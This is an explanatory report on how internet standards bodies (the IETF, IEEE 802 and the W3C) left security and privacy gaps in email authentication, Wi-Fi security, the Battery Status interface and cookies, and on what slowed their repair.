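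Under ARC, the list checks Ana's message when it arrives and records that DKIM passed for example.com. The list then changes the subject, adds the footer and signs its record. The message fails DMARC at Carol's server, but the server can read the record and accept the message anyway.

However, the record is only as trustworthy as the list that created it. The swindler can run his own forwarding server and sign a false statement that his forged bill passed every check. The signature is valid because it proves only who made the statement. Carol's server therefore needs to know which of thousands of forwarders to trust.

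ARC was published as an experiment in July 2019 without a way to answer that question. Adams and Levine report that even the early users did not build robust reputation systems. These users kept lists of trusted forwarders, which worked between known partners but not across the open internet. ARC also worked inside single companies, which already trusted their own servers. Because ARC does not record what a forwarder changed, Carol's server cannot check whether the list added a harmless footer or a fraudulent link. According to Word to the Wise's *DKIM2* (2026), most receivers say they cannot use or trust ARC signatures.

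The evidence on ARC's use is mixed. In a January 2026 debate over whether to revive the DMARC group to retire ARC, Seth Blank (2026), then one of the group's chairs and an editor of the ARC specification, said he had seen strong adoption. He argued that whatever replaced ARC should retire it. Google has asked services that regularly forward mail to add ARC records. According to CaptainDNS's *Is ARC Dead*, the case for retirement is that adoption and trust between domains never reached the scale ARC assumed. Both accounts can be true, since a few large providers can benefit from using ARC with hand-picked partners while a small mailing list gets little from it.

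The IETF revived the group in April 2026 for the single task of retiring ARC. The IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)* states that ARC had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact" and gives the group six months to agree on a document making it Historic. On 14 November the group's chair, Barry Leiba, proposed setting that document aside until the IETF had finished ARC's successor, according to Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026) and Touil's *IETF Puts ARC Retirement on Hold Until DKIM2 Is Finished* (2026). He asked for comments by the end of the month. ARC remains an experiment that the IETF has neither endorsed nor formally ended.

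### The revised DMARC and DKIM2

On 20 May 2026 DMARC joined the IETF's standards track, more than fourteen years after its announcement. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) says work on the revision began in earnest after the group finished ARC in 2019. Among other changes, receivers now work upwards through DNS records to find which organisation controls mail.example.com. They previously used the Public Suffix List, a file that volunteers maintain outside the IETF.

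The new specification, whose last draft was Herr and Levine (2025), *Domain-based Message Authentication*, also addresses mailing lists. Domains whose users might post to lists SHOULD NOT publish a "reject" policy, and receivers MUST NOT refuse a message solely because of such a policy. The first rule is only a recommendation, so Yahoo can keep its policy and still conform. The second allows Carol's server to accept Ana's message, but the server still has no reliable way to tell that the message is Ana's.

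The IETF gave the DKIM group a new charter for DKIM2 in February 2025, according to CaptainDNS's *DKIM2*, and the group missed its target of submitting the documents by the end of that year. The November 2026 draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), requires each server that forwards a message to add a numbered signature covering where the message came from and where it is going next. A server that changes the message must also attach a "recipe" for undoing the change.

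Ana's list would attach a recipe that restores the old subject and copies every line of the text except the footer. Carol's server would follow it to recover what Ana wrote, then check the hospital's original signature, without having to trust the list. The server could identify exactly which words the list added, but it would still have to decide whether the footer is safe, because a dishonest list operator could add a fraudulent link there.

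Large providers also want DKIM2 because it helps detect replay attacks. An ordinary DKIM signature does not cover the delivery address, so a fraudster who obtains one genuine signed message can resend it to millions of people without breaking the signature. In 2025 fraudsters did this with PayPal notices, typing their own text into an address field. DKIM2 signs the destination, so a receiver can detect the copies. Employees of Yahoo, Google and the mail company Fastmail wrote the draft. Adams and Levine say that attention moved away from ARC as the community gave priority to replay attacks. Levine (2024) had noted that the people who invented ARC were now working on DKIM2, and expected everyone to forget ARC once DKIM2 was in use. The repair for mailing lists is therefore advancing along with a protection that the largest providers want for themselves.

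It is still unclear which group should decide whether DMARC counts a message as a pass for example.com when Carol's server recovers Ana's original. At a meeting in May 2026, whose chat log the IETF (2026) published, Levine said that DKIM2 should sit beneath DMARC just as DKIM does, "give or take some way to fudge From: changes". The DMARC group cannot take on that exception, because its charter forbids it to adopt any document except the one retiring ARC. The DKIM group would have to write the rule, or the IETF would need another charter.

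Some coordination is under way. The IETF scheduled four working groups and two Birds-of-a-Feather sessions on mail for its November 2026 meeting. It is also preparing to sign messages with DKIM2 on its own mailing lists, starting with the DKIM group's (Touil, 2026, *IETF to Test DKIM2 Signing on Its Own Mailing Lists*). The lists will keep rewriting the From line during the test, so it will not yet show whether they can stop.

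### What Google and Yahoo required in 2024

While the IETF was revising DMARC, Google and Yahoo, the two largest consumer mail providers, made it close to compulsory. They announced their rules in October 2023 and began applying them in February 2024. Every sender to Gmail needs SPF or DKIM. Anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts needs both, plus a DMARC record and a From address whose domain matches the one verified by SPF or DKIM. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mail service in 2025.

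Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. The specifications had barely changed, so the fall must have come mainly from the new rules. This is unusually clear evidence for the incentive explanation, because SPF and DKIM had been available for well over a decade and senders acted once they risked being unable to reach Gmail users.

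However, the figure measures authentication, and a swindler's fraudulent mail can pass all three checks if he registers his own domain. Bulk senders can also satisfy the rules with a DMARC policy of "none", which gives the domain's owner reports but does not ask anyone to block forgeries. Accepting that policy let Google and Yahoo avoid repeating the damage of 2014, because a message from such a domain can still arrive if it fails DMARC after passing through a mailing list.

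### Patents, rival firms and the gap between groups

Patents and technical disagreement explain MARID's failure in 2004 better than the division of work does. Rivalry alone would not have caused it, since Yahoo and Cisco also had competing designs, and their engineers were able to combine them into one signature. MARID's members had to choose which address to protect, under licence terms that some of them could not accept.

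The division of work is a stronger explanation for the delay between DKIM's first standard in 2007 and DMARC's announcement in 2012. The rule that joins SPF and DKIM to the From line is short, and engineers could have written it as soon as both existed. But SPF had no working group after MARID closed, and the DKIM group worked only on signatures, so its add-on relied on DKIM alone. No IETF group was responsible for combining the two. Companies with a direct interest in stopping forgeries eventually wrote the rule outside the IETF, as companies have since done with protocols for AI agents.

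Leaving out mailing lists almost certainly helped them move faster. Negotiating with the developers of list software would have brought in people with no stake in protecting PayPal, and the IETF, which runs on mailing lists, could hardly have ignored the problem. The omission was not enough on its own, though. ADSP also left lists unprotected and was an IETF standard, but the large providers had not committed to enforcing it.

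The omission also made the problem harder to repair later. By the time the DMARC group began work in 2014, the industry's rule already applied to billions of mailboxes, so the group had to fit any solution around it. Its charter put mailing lists first, and its members included many of the engineers who had written DMARC. But twelve years later it still had no repair that an ordinary list operator could rely on, mainly because ARC required receivers to do the laborious work of judging strangers' servers for the benefit of other people's lists.

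## Case history: Wi-Fi security at the IEEE

In the email case, no IETF group was responsible for the rule that joined two working checks. Wi-Fi has a similar gap between two IEEE groups, but one of those groups also made serious mistakes on its own, so the two kinds of failure can be compared. Wi-Fi is the brand under which an industry association markets products based on the IEEE's 802.11 standard (van Oorschot, 2021, *Computer Security and the Internet*). The 802.11 group belongs to IEEE 802, the committee for local networks. The 802.1 group, also part of IEEE 802, writes rules that the committee's different kinds of network share.

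### What was wrong with WEP

Anyone within range can receive a radio signal, so the 1997 standard included an encryption scheme, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), meant to make a wireless link about as private as a cable. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) says WEP was supposed to stop casual eavesdropping, keep strangers off the network and reveal tampering.

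WEP uses a cipher called RC4 to turn a secret key into a keystream, a long run of random-looking bits. The sender flips each bit of the message where the keystream has a 1, and the receiver generates the same keystream and flips them back. This is safe only if the sender never uses a keystream twice. For example, if the keystream 0011 encrypts both 1010 and 0110, the results are 1001 and 0101. An eavesdropper who combines these the same way gets 1100, which is also what the two original messages give when combined, because the keystream cancels out. If he knows the first message, perhaps because he emailed it to the victim, he can work out the second.

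To vary the keystream, WEP joins the secret key to a 24-bit number, the initialisation vector, which is sent unencrypted with each packet. A busy access point would use all 16.8 million or so of these numbers in about 11 hours. A sender that chose them at random would probably repeat one within about 5,000 packets, and some network cards restarted from zero whenever they were plugged in. The standard recommended a new number for each packet but did not require it, so a product could use the same number for every packet and still conform.

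The protection against tampering was a checksum called CRC-32, which engineers use to catch accidental errors. It uses no secret, and an attacker who flips chosen bits of an encrypted message can calculate which bits of the checksum to flip to match, without being able to read either. He can then change the destination address on an encrypted packet to his own, and the access point will decrypt the packet and forward it to him over the internet.

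The standard also left key distribution to an unspecified outside mechanism, and most networks gave every user the same key. Arbaugh, Shankar and Wan (2001) criticised the committee for leaving difficult issues such as key management unresolved.

### Who checked it

The first criticism of WEP came from people close to the committee. Dan Simon, Bernard Aboba and Tim Moore of Microsoft submitted a paper on its weaknesses in March 2000. In October, Jesse Walker of Intel submitted "Unsafe at any key size". His main point was that a longer key would not help because the initialisation vectors would still repeat. Borisov and colleagues circulated their attacks in January 2001 and drew national newspaper coverage.

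That summer, *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4* (Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir, 2001) revealed a worse flaw. It showed that some RC4 keys leave patterns in the first part of the keystream. WEP exposed this weakness because it built keys in a way that let an eavesdropper see part of each one. The paper described RC4 as "completely insecure" when used this way. In August, *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP* (Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin, 2001) reported recovering a 128-bit key from a real network.

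The evidence on who reviewed WEP before 1997 is indirect. Borisov and colleagues wrote that review by the cryptographic community would almost surely have removed many of the flaws, which implies that no such review took place. They inferred this from the design, so it does not establish that no cryptographer was involved. They also noted that WEP's designers apparently knew the danger of reusing a keystream. But the weakness of checksums like CRC-32 was already in the research literature, and in 1996 Steven Bellovin had described similar attacks on IPsec, the IETF's protocol for encrypting internet traffic.

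The division of work explains little of WEP's flaws, since one group wrote both the cipher rules and the checksum. Borisov and colleagues blame network engineers' lack of specialist knowledge, though the engineers had sound reasons for choosing RC4 and CRC-32, which were fast and simple. US export restrictions account for the standard's short 40-bit key, but the attacks also worked on longer keys.

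### A login from another group

The 802.11 group set up Task Group I to replace WEP. The task group chose 802.1X for the login, which the 802.1 group had developed as a supplement to its standard for bridges, devices that join wired networks. The IEEE approved 802.1X in June 2001, less than fifteen months after approving the project (IEEE, 2001).

On a wired network, 802.1X controls the port a computer plugs into. The port carries only login messages until a separate server accepts the user's credentials, and then it opens to other traffic. A wired port normally has one computer on it, but a radio channel has no physical ports, so an access point has to recognise each laptop by its hardware address, which anyone nearby can read and copy.

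The 802.1 group knew that shared media were a problem. Its standard, 802.1X, required a distinct association between each computer and the network, and gave as an example an 802.11 association, the connection a laptop makes with an access point. *802.1X Misuses* (Johnston, 2002), a submission to the 802.11 group, reproduces the passage. The standard also warned that without a *secure* association the scheme was "highly vulnerable to attack", a warning quoted in Computerworld's *Researchers crack new security spec*. An 802.11 association was not secure, because the messages that created and ended it carried no proof of who had sent them. The 802.1 group had assumed a protection that the 802.11 group had not yet written, while the 802.11 group was counting on 802.1X to control access.

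In February 2002, Mishra and Arbaugh, in *An Initial Security Analysis of the IEEE 802.1X Standard*, described two attacks they had carried out. In the first, session hijacking, the attacker waits until a user, such as a hospital doctor on her laptop, has logged in.

| Step | Ana's laptop | Access point's port for Ana's address | With the later repair, 802.11i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana logs in | Connected | Open | Laptop and access point also share a new key |
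| The attacker sends the laptop a "disconnect" message in the access point's name | Disconnected | Still open | Ana loses her connection |
| The attacker copies Ana's hardware address and sends data | Disconnected | Open to the attacker | The access point discards the data, because the attacker lacks the key |

The laptop and the access point each keep one record of the radio connection and another of the login. Onder (2004) traces the attack through these records in *Session Hijacking Attacks in Wireless Local Area Networks*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The access point changes its login record if the laptop logs off or starts a new login, and the forged message causes neither. The attacker can also keep Ana's laptop waiting by repeatedly sending it the opening message of a new login. Arbaugh told InfoWorld, whose article Computerworld reprinted, that the stolen session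 would last until the next timeout, usually about an hour.

The second attack works because 802.1X controlled only the network's side of the port. The laptop accepted any device that identified itself as an access point, so an attacker could sit between the laptop and the real access point, posing as each to the other.

Cisco and Orinoco, which made wireless equipment, replied that strong encryption would reduce the hijack to a loss of service. Onder reached the same conclusion about 802.11i. Arbaugh objected to any use of encryption to control access, because anyone who broke the cipher would also get past the login.

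### Tying the two standards together

People in both groups were soon working on the gap. In June 2002 Aboba addressed *IEEE 802.1X Pre-Authentication* to both Task Group I and the 802.1 group revising 802.1X. He listed the link between the two sets of records among the major outstanding issues, and warned that nobody could judge the security of 802.1X on wireless networks from its own text. He proposed that laptops log in before associating, so that 802.11's records would determine which traffic to accept, without using the 802.1X ports. In October Johnston proposed keeping the ports and assigning one to each association.

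IEEE (2004) published the result, 802.11i, in July 2004. After the login, the laptop and the access point exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh key that depends on both devices' hardware addresses. They then encrypt with CCMP, a scheme based on the AES cipher. CCMP's packet numbers have 48 bits instead of WEP's 24, so the busy access point that exhausted WEP's numbers in 11 hours would take about 21,000 years to exhaust CCMP's.

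The 2007 edition of 802.11, quoted in *802.1x security hole* (Scagnetto, 2007), also states that ending an 802.11 authentication closes the matching 802.1X port. The new key keeps the attacker out, but the port rule alone would not have stopped the hijack, because the forged message went to the laptop and the access point would not have closed the port.

This case is strong evidence that dividing work between groups can create a flaw, but weaker evidence that it causes lasting neglect. The repair came about two and a half years after Mishra and Arbaugh's paper, compared with eleven years for route leaks. The 802.11 group could add keys on its own side without waiting for 802.1, whereas the routing groups each needed another to act first. Manufacturers also had a strong commercial reason to hurry, since companies could refuse to buy insecure equipment. In 2003 their association, now the Wi-Fi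 Alliance, began certifying products as WPA, using a draft of 802.11i. WPA relied on TKIP, a stopgap that changed keys frequently and ran on existing cards after a software update, while AES generally needed new hardware.

Part of the login still depended on a third group, the IETF, because 802.1X carries its login messages in the IETF's Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP), which supports many methods of proving identity. The method that 802.1X required could neither prove the network's identity to the user nor produce keys. Task Group I listed what a wireless method must do but made none compulsory, so two conforming products might have no login method in common. Aboba suggested that a method could become compulsory if the IETF standardised a suitable one. In 2005 Aboba, Walker and Dorothy Stanley published the wireless requirements as an IETF document, RFC 4017, which did not choose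 a method either.

### Management frames wait until 2009

Wi-Fi devices set up and end connections with messages called management frames. In 2002, Aboba argued for protecting these frames and described two ways to do it. 802.11i left them unprotected, so anyone could still disconnect a user by forging one. *Security Analysis and Improvements for IEEE 802.11i* (He and Mitchell, 2005) found that CCMP appeared to protect the secrecy and integrity of data effectively, but that the design did not emphasise availability and several attacks could interrupt service.

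In 2009 the IEEE published 802.11w, which uses the keys from the handshake to authenticate the messages that end a connection. A connected laptop can therefore ignore forged ones. A laptop that has not yet connected has no key, so its first messages can still be forged. 802.11w was optional, and many products left it off. The Wi-Fi Alliance made it compulsory in WPA3, the security programme it launched in 2018, and has required WPA3 for newly certified devices since July 2020.

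The 802.11 group owned all of these messages, yet it took seven years to turn Aboba's proposal into a standard, much longer than it took to close the gap with 802.1X. The most likely reason is that a forged disconnection is a nuisance rather than a theft. Manufacturers lost few sales over it, and equipment that ignored the problem worked normally until someone attacked it. The incentive explanation predicts this pattern.

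### What the proof of 802.11i left out

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, published in 2005 by He, Mitchell and three colleagues, proved that the handshake lets the laptop and the access point confirm each other's identity and agree on a key that nobody else knows. Jakob Jonsson had proved in 2002 that the encryption method behind CCMP is secure as long as the sender never uses the same packet number twice with one key.

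In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of KU Leuven in Belgium, broke the combination of WPA2's four-way handshake and its encryption protocol with an attack called KRACK (key reinstallation attack). A laptop installs the encryption key after receiving the third message of the handshake, which it acknowledges with the fourth. If the fourth message was lost, the access point sent the third again, and a laptop that followed the standard reinstalled the same key and reset its packet numbers.

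An attacker can block the fourth message. Ana's laptop then encrypts new data with packet numbers it has already used, which repeats the keystream, as WEP did. The attacker never learns the key or forges a handshake message, so what He and Mitchell's group proved remains true. Jonsson's proof also holds, but it assumes that packet numbers never repeat under the same key, and the laptop has repeated them. Neither proof covered the step between the handshake and encryption, in which the laptop installs the key.

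The mistake was in the specification. Windows and Apple's iOS avoided the main form of the attack because they ignored the repeated third message, contrary to the standard. Some versions of Linux and Android erased the key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggested, so the second time they installed a key made entirely of zeros, which was worse than reusing the original. Manufacturers fixed the flaw with software that does not reinstall a key already in use.

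The boundary behind KRACK was between the parts that researchers chose to analyse, not between working groups, since one task group wrote both the handshake and the encryption rules. Henderson and Clark's fan makers similarly had sound components but paid too little attention to how they affected one another. Merging groups would not prevent this kind of error unless someone also took responsibility for examining the whole.

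### Paying to read the standard

Borisov and colleagues partly blamed the price of IEEE documents for the lack of outside review. The 802.11 standard cost hundreds of dollars, and they thanked two colleagues for help getting access to it. They argued that a group designing a security protocol should invite security researchers to analyse it.

The IEEE programme now called IEEE GET, begun in 2001, makes 802 standards free to download six months after publication. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that six months is about as long as manufacturers need to build a new standard into their products. By then it is too late for a reviewer to keep a flaw out of those products. The IETF, by contrast, publishes its drafts free of charge and sought academic analysis of TLS 1.3 before finishing it.

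The standard's price probably delayed the discovery of WEP's flaws, but it is uncertain by how much. Few people used Wi-Fi before 1999, so researchers had little reason to study it, and the first critics already took part in the committee's work. Price cannot explain why KRACK went unnoticed for thirteen years, because 802.11i became free within months and researchers had studied it closely enough to publish a security proof.

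### Security review at IEEE 802 since WEP

IEEE 802 has since done more of its security work in the 802.1 group. In December 2002 IEEE (2002) circulated a draft architecture, based on 802.1X, for protecting links in networks that mix wired Ethernet with Wi-Fi. The group's page, IEEE's *802.1X*, lists later security projects, including two revisions of 802.1X, encryption for wired links (802.1AE) and secure device identities (802.1AR). It also lists 802E, which in 2020 became a recommended practice on privacy for all IEEE 802 technologies.

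Other groups can reuse these documents, but the documents do not require a security specialist from outside a group to examine its draft. IEEE 802's criteria for approving a project cover its market, compatibility with other 802 standards, differences from them, and technical and economic feasibility. Wireless projects must also address coexistence with other users of the same radio spectrum. The criteria have no separate heading for security.

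## What the archives show about outside review

The IETF and the W3C have developed an outside check, called horizontal review, that IEEE 802 does not require. Specialists from outside a group examine its draft for one concern, such as security, privacy or accessibility. Both bodies also publish their drafts, minutes and mailing lists, so researchers can study what happens to a protection as a document moves through the process.

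### The IETF's compulsory security section

Since 1993 the IETF has required every RFC to include a section called Security Considerations. The rule first appeared in a style guide, which gave no advice on what the section should contain, and many authors wrote that their document raised no security issues. During the 1990s almost every new RFC came to mention security. But Rabkin, Doty and Mulligan looked at a selection from 1996 for *Facilitate, don't mandate* (2010) and found few sections with any substance, all of them brief.

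In 2003 the IETF published RFC 3552, which gives detailed instructions for writing the security considerations sections of RFCs. Authors should normally assume that an attacker can read, change and forge anything sent over the network. They must say which attacks their protocol stops, which it does not, and which are out of scope and why. These sections have generally been longer since about 2000, although many are still very short.

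These instructions let a group exclude an attack if it gives a reason. The reason can be the group's charter, as it partly was for route leaks in the BGP threat model. The exclusion remained even though a security reviewer remarked on the document's narrow scope.

Software checks that each draft has the compulsory security section, and volunteers in the Security Directorate read it. One early participant recalled that free lunches helped attract the first volunteers. The two security area directors have more power, because they sit on the IESG and can hold up a document until its authors deal with a problem. IETF participants told an interviewer that this power made authors take security seriously, and one called the directors "a force to be reckoned with". A few insiders' accounts are limited evidence, but they agree with the record that the compulsory section got authors to mention security,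 and that it took people with the power to block documents to get them to write something useful.

The directorate assigns its reviewers particular documents. A reviewer can ask the authors to fix a flaw or add a warning. But if the protection also needs text from another group, the authors cannot supply that text. An area director could propose a new charter, but that starts a separate negotiation.

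### Privacy and mass surveillance

Privacy review developed more slowly. In 2003 John Morris and Alan Davidson proposed that the IETF assess every standard's effect on public policy, which would have covered privacy. Rabkin and colleagues report that the proposal met "near-total apathy". Nobody commented publicly on the draft, and it expired.

Interest in privacy had grown by 2010, when the IAB, the W3C, the Internet Society and MIT held the meeting described in Cooper's *Report from the Internet Privacy Workshop* (2012). In July 2013 the IETF published RFC 6973, which lists threats to privacy and questions for authors to ask about their designs, but does not require a privacy section. By 2015 about a fifth of new RFCs mentioned privacy, while nearly all mentioned security. The IETF had also set up a Privacy Directorate, but closed it because it did so little.

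Disclosures by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, changed the IETF's priorities within months. Starting in June 2013, newspapers reported that the agency was monitoring internet traffic on a vast scale and had secretly weakened an encryption standard. At the IETF's November meeting, the chair of the IAB asked several hundred people whether the IETF should treat pervasive surveillance as an attack. IETF participants hum to show support. The hum in favour was strong, and nobody hummed against.

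Since 2014, RFC 7258 has required designers to consider mass surveillance when they write or revise a protocol, although they need not give it a separate section. The policy applies to every working group, whatever its charter.

Browser makers then went further than the specifications. HTTP/2, a new version of the protocol that carries web pages, does not require encryption, but browser makers announced that they would support it only over encrypted connections, so websites that wanted to use it had to encrypt. Some makers of network equipment that processes traffic in transit objected to the spread of encryption, which would stop their products from reading that traffic.

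### How the W3C reviews drafts

The W3C's reviews for accessibility and for use in different languages are older and more formal than its reviews for privacy. One group writes accessibility standards and comments on other groups' drafts, and another advises on languages and scripts. A group's charter usually names the other groups that should comment on its work. Before a draft can advance, the group writing it must show that outsiders have reviewed it.

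The Privacy Interest Group, which dates from 2011, consists of volunteers from universities, companies and civil society. It usually comments when a working group asks. In 2015 the Technical Architecture Group published a questionnaire that authors can use to check their own designs for security and privacy problems. As late as 2017, the W3C's process rules did not specifically require a privacy review.

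Around 2015, about 20% of W3C documents mentioned privacy and 35% mentioned security, and neither share had changed much. Mentions of security in IETF documents had jumped when a security section became compulsory. Attempts to set up a formal privacy process at the W3C made less progress than informal advice, apparently because its groups work independently of one another. Doty (2020), in *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards*, argues that the internet cannot achieve its potential unless people understand and improve processes like these.

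In 2025 the W3C moved security review from a loose set of volunteers to a chartered Security Interest Group. This gives working groups a regular place to send their drafts, though the group that wrote a draft still has to make any changes.

A privacy design can also fail to pass from one standards body to another when both know about it but disagree about whether it is practical. The IETF's Geopriv group developed a format that attached users' rules for how others might use their location to the location data itself. When the W3C worked on an interface for websites to request a visitor's location, critics rejected the IETF's model as too complex for the web.

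### The Battery Status interface

The Battery Status API was a browser interface that let a web page check how full the device's battery was, whether it was charging, and how long it would take to charge or run down. An online word processor could use this information to save work more often when the battery was low.

The W3C published the first draft in April 2011. By May 2012 the specification had become a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage at which the W3C invites browser makers to build the feature. The specification described the effect on privacy as "minimal" without any supporting analysis. *Battery Status Not Included* (Olejnik, Englehardt and Narayanan, 2017) reconstructs what happened next. Olejnik was among the researchers who found the problem in 2015, so the paper partly describes its authors' own work.

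The main danger was fingerprinting, in which a tracker recognises a device by its combination of properties instead of storing anything on it. If a battery reading, a list of fonts and a screen setting each have 100 equally common values, one property narrows a device down to 1% of all devices, but the three together can distinguish a million devices. Authors who consider only their own interface can therefore underestimate the risk. On most systems the battery level had two digits, but the researchers estimated that the level and the two times together had millions of possible values. A tracker that saw the same values on two websites at about the same moment could infer that both visits came from the same device, even if the user had deleted their cookies in between.

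Firefox on Linux had a worse flaw, because it passed on the operating system's figure without rounding it. A tracker could use a series of these readings to work out the battery's capacity, which changes little from day to day. Suppose, for simplicity, that the capacity is a whole number of units below 50. A reading of exactly 3/7 means the capacity is a multiple of 7. A later reading of exactly 3/5 means it is also a multiple of 5, so it must be 35.

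Firefox began to round the figure, and Chrome limited its precision as a precaution. The W3C added advice for browser makers, such as asking the user's permission and turning the interface off in private browsing, but a browser could ignore this advice and still conform. In November 2016 Olejnik and colleagues scanned the home pages of 50,000 popular websites and found the interface in use on 841. Scripts from 33 outside companies accounted for most of this use. Sixteen used the readings to track or identify devices, eight used them for purposes such as measuring performance, and the researchers could not classify the other nine.

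Uber had disclosed that people with low batteries were more willing to pay its higher prices at busy times, raising fears that companies might charge them more. Firefox withdrew the battery interface from websites in March 2017, and the developers of WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari, had already deleted it. According to Olejnik and colleagues, browser makers had never before removed an entire interface over privacy. Chrome had not announced a decision by then.

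A single working group wrote this specification, but the risk came from outside its text, through connections to the operating system and to other information that browsers reveal. Olejnik and colleagues recommend that reviewers test working software as well as read the draft. Reviewers who did this with a later interface for light sensors found a similar rounding problem, which Chrome and Firefox both addressed. The battery interface was easy to remove because few websites had a legitimate use for it.

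### What happened to the limits on cookies

Cookies had many more legitimate uses, and the tracking they allowed was worth much more money. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website gives a browser, which sends it back on later visits so that, for example, a shop can remember what is in a customer's basket. Netscape introduced cookies in its browser in September 1994, and in December 1995 the IETF's HTTP group formed a subgroup to standardise them. David Kristol of Bell Labs led the subgroup. Its members included Lou Montulli, who had written Netscape's specification.

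In February 1996 the subgroup identified a threat from third-party cookies. Suppose a patient reads about heart disease on a news site that carries an advertisement from ads.example. Her browser fetches the advertisement from that company's server, which can send a cookie with it. When she later visits a travel insurer's site that carries advertisements from the same company, her browser returns the cookie to the company, normally with the address of the page she is reading. The company now knows that the same browser visited both pages, although she never chose to visit ads.example.

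The subgroup's draft told browsers to refuse third-party cookies unless the user turned them on. The default mattered because most people leave settings alone. In a later measurement covering more than a billion page views, users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies.

Outside review made the draft cookie standard stricter. In October 1996 the IESG objected that it was too lenient about which cookies a browser could accept, and agreeing on new wording took until December. The IETF published the standard as RFC 2109 in February 1997, about seven months after the subgroup had essentially finished it. In the fourteen months since the subgroup began, Microsoft's browser had become a serious rival to Netscape's, and advertising networks such as DoubleClick, incorporated in January 1996, had become common.

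Advertising networks protested that blocking third-party cookies by default threatened their business. They had not known that the IETF was writing the standard, and the IETF subgroup had known little about them when it started. Netscape and Microsoft gave away their browsers but sold server software, and many of the companies that bought it wanted targeted advertising. Netscape added an option to block third-party cookies, but both companies' browsers still accepted them by default.

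The two browsers also treated some of the standard's new features differently, so the IETF had to revise it. By August 1997 the group was repeating the same arguments. It took out the privacy rules, agreed on the technical parts, and then put the rules back without further objection. The IESG held the result for about two years, apparently because it wanted stronger guidance on how websites should use cookies. The revision, RFC 2965, came out in October 2000, and the main browser makers largely ignored it. Earlier that year, DoubleClick's merger with Abacus Direct, a marketing database company, had set off a federal investigation after reports that DoubleClick had compiled profiles of 100,000 internet users without their knowledge and planned to sell them.

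The structural explanation does not account for this failure. One subgroup owned the rule and saw the danger a year before publication, and its outside reviewers wanted the rule to be stricter. The specification contained the protection, but the companies that had to switch it on earned money from customers who wanted it off. The review process may have contributed by delaying publication. If the IETF had published in mid-1996, fewer businesses would have depended on tracking, although browser makers could still have changed the default later.

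The IETF's 2011 cookie standard, RFC 6265, let browsers choose their own policy on third-party cookies. The IESG approved a replacement in December 2025 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2025). *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the November 2026 text of that replacement, acknowledges that cookies have "many historical flaws" in security and privacy. Two of its editors work for Google and one for Apple. Apple's Safari has blocked third-party cookies by default since 2020. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, cancelled its plan to remove them from Chrome (KampaignLab, *The Cookieless Future in 2026*, 2026).

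### How commercial rivalry slows a working group

The cookie standard became harder to agree on as more companies came to depend on the web. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, tested whether commercial interest slowed the IETF's work in general. He collected 2,601 drafts that were submitted to working groups between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. For each draft, he measured the group's commercial interest as the share of email domains on its mailing list that belonged to businesses, mostly domains ending in .com or .net. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

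A working group with many companies might be slow because its technology is difficult, so Simcoe compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that working groups also publish. These documents go through the same process but do not carry the IETF's endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If a rise in commercial interest delays standards but not these documents, rivalry is a likelier cause than difficulty.

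Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. Each additional percentage point of business participation added 7.8 days to the time for a standard, relative to the other documents. Business participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days. The estimate per percentage point was 5.4 days when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, and 12.3 days when he allowed for authors moving controversial drafts off the standards track.

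The comparison within working groups is the most useful here because it shows rivalry slowing standards even where the division of work stays the same. The email group MARID, which closed after a dispute over competing designs and Microsoft's patents, is an extreme example. Simcoe did not measure whether the delayed standards contained fewer protections, and in his model some delays can improve a design. He also studied competition over whose technology would be adopted, but with many protections the problem is that no company wants to pay for them.

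### What predicts whether a standard gets used

Standards have continued to take longer to publish. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) analysed 8,711 RFCs and 2.4 million emails in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*. The median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. The documents referred to more earlier work, which suggests that protocols increasingly depend on one another, but they had not become longer, and the number of references was not strongly related to the delay. RFC authors were also exchanging emails with many more people. In a memo published by the RFC Editor (2021), Christian Huitema traced delays in random samples of RFCs from 1998, 2008 and 2018. McQuistin and colleagues report that he found the working group stage to be the main source.

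They also looked for features that predict whether a standard gets used. Earlier researchers had judged which of 251 RFCs from 1983 to 2011 had come into wide use, and 155 of the 251 had enough data for the new analysis. The table gives the results that matter most for the two explanations. The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if the feature made no difference.

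| Feature of the RFC | Link with wide use | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces an earlier RFC | Positive | 0.001 |
| Only the two ends of a connection need to install it | Positive | 0.035 |
| The whole internet may need to install it | Negative | 0.033 |
| Labelled as a security feature | None clear | 0.253 |
| Labelled "change to others" | None | 1.000 |

The number of parties that must install a standard seems to affect its adoption. This fits the difference between origin validation, which helps as soon as one distant network checks, and BGPsec, which needs every network on the path to take part. It also fits the incentive explanation, since early adopters gain less when a protection needs many others to join.

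The last row comes closest to testing the structural explanation, since a protocol that requires changes to others may need several groups to act. The lack of any link is only slight evidence against that explanation, because the sample is small and contains only published RFCs. If a division between groups stopped a protection from being written, the sample would not include it.

Some protections need both the IETF and the W3C, so the people who work in both are important. *How Well Woven is the Web?*, a set of slides from a research project on the two bodies, covers 9,565 RFCs, 413 W3C Recommendations and 4.3 million emails from 2004 to 2023. The bodies increasingly discuss the same topics, but few people take part in both. People active in both send about 20% of the W3C's messages but write only about 5% of its documents. They are well placed to notice a gap between the bodies, but they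 may have to persuade someone else to write the text that closes it.

### What the archives leave out

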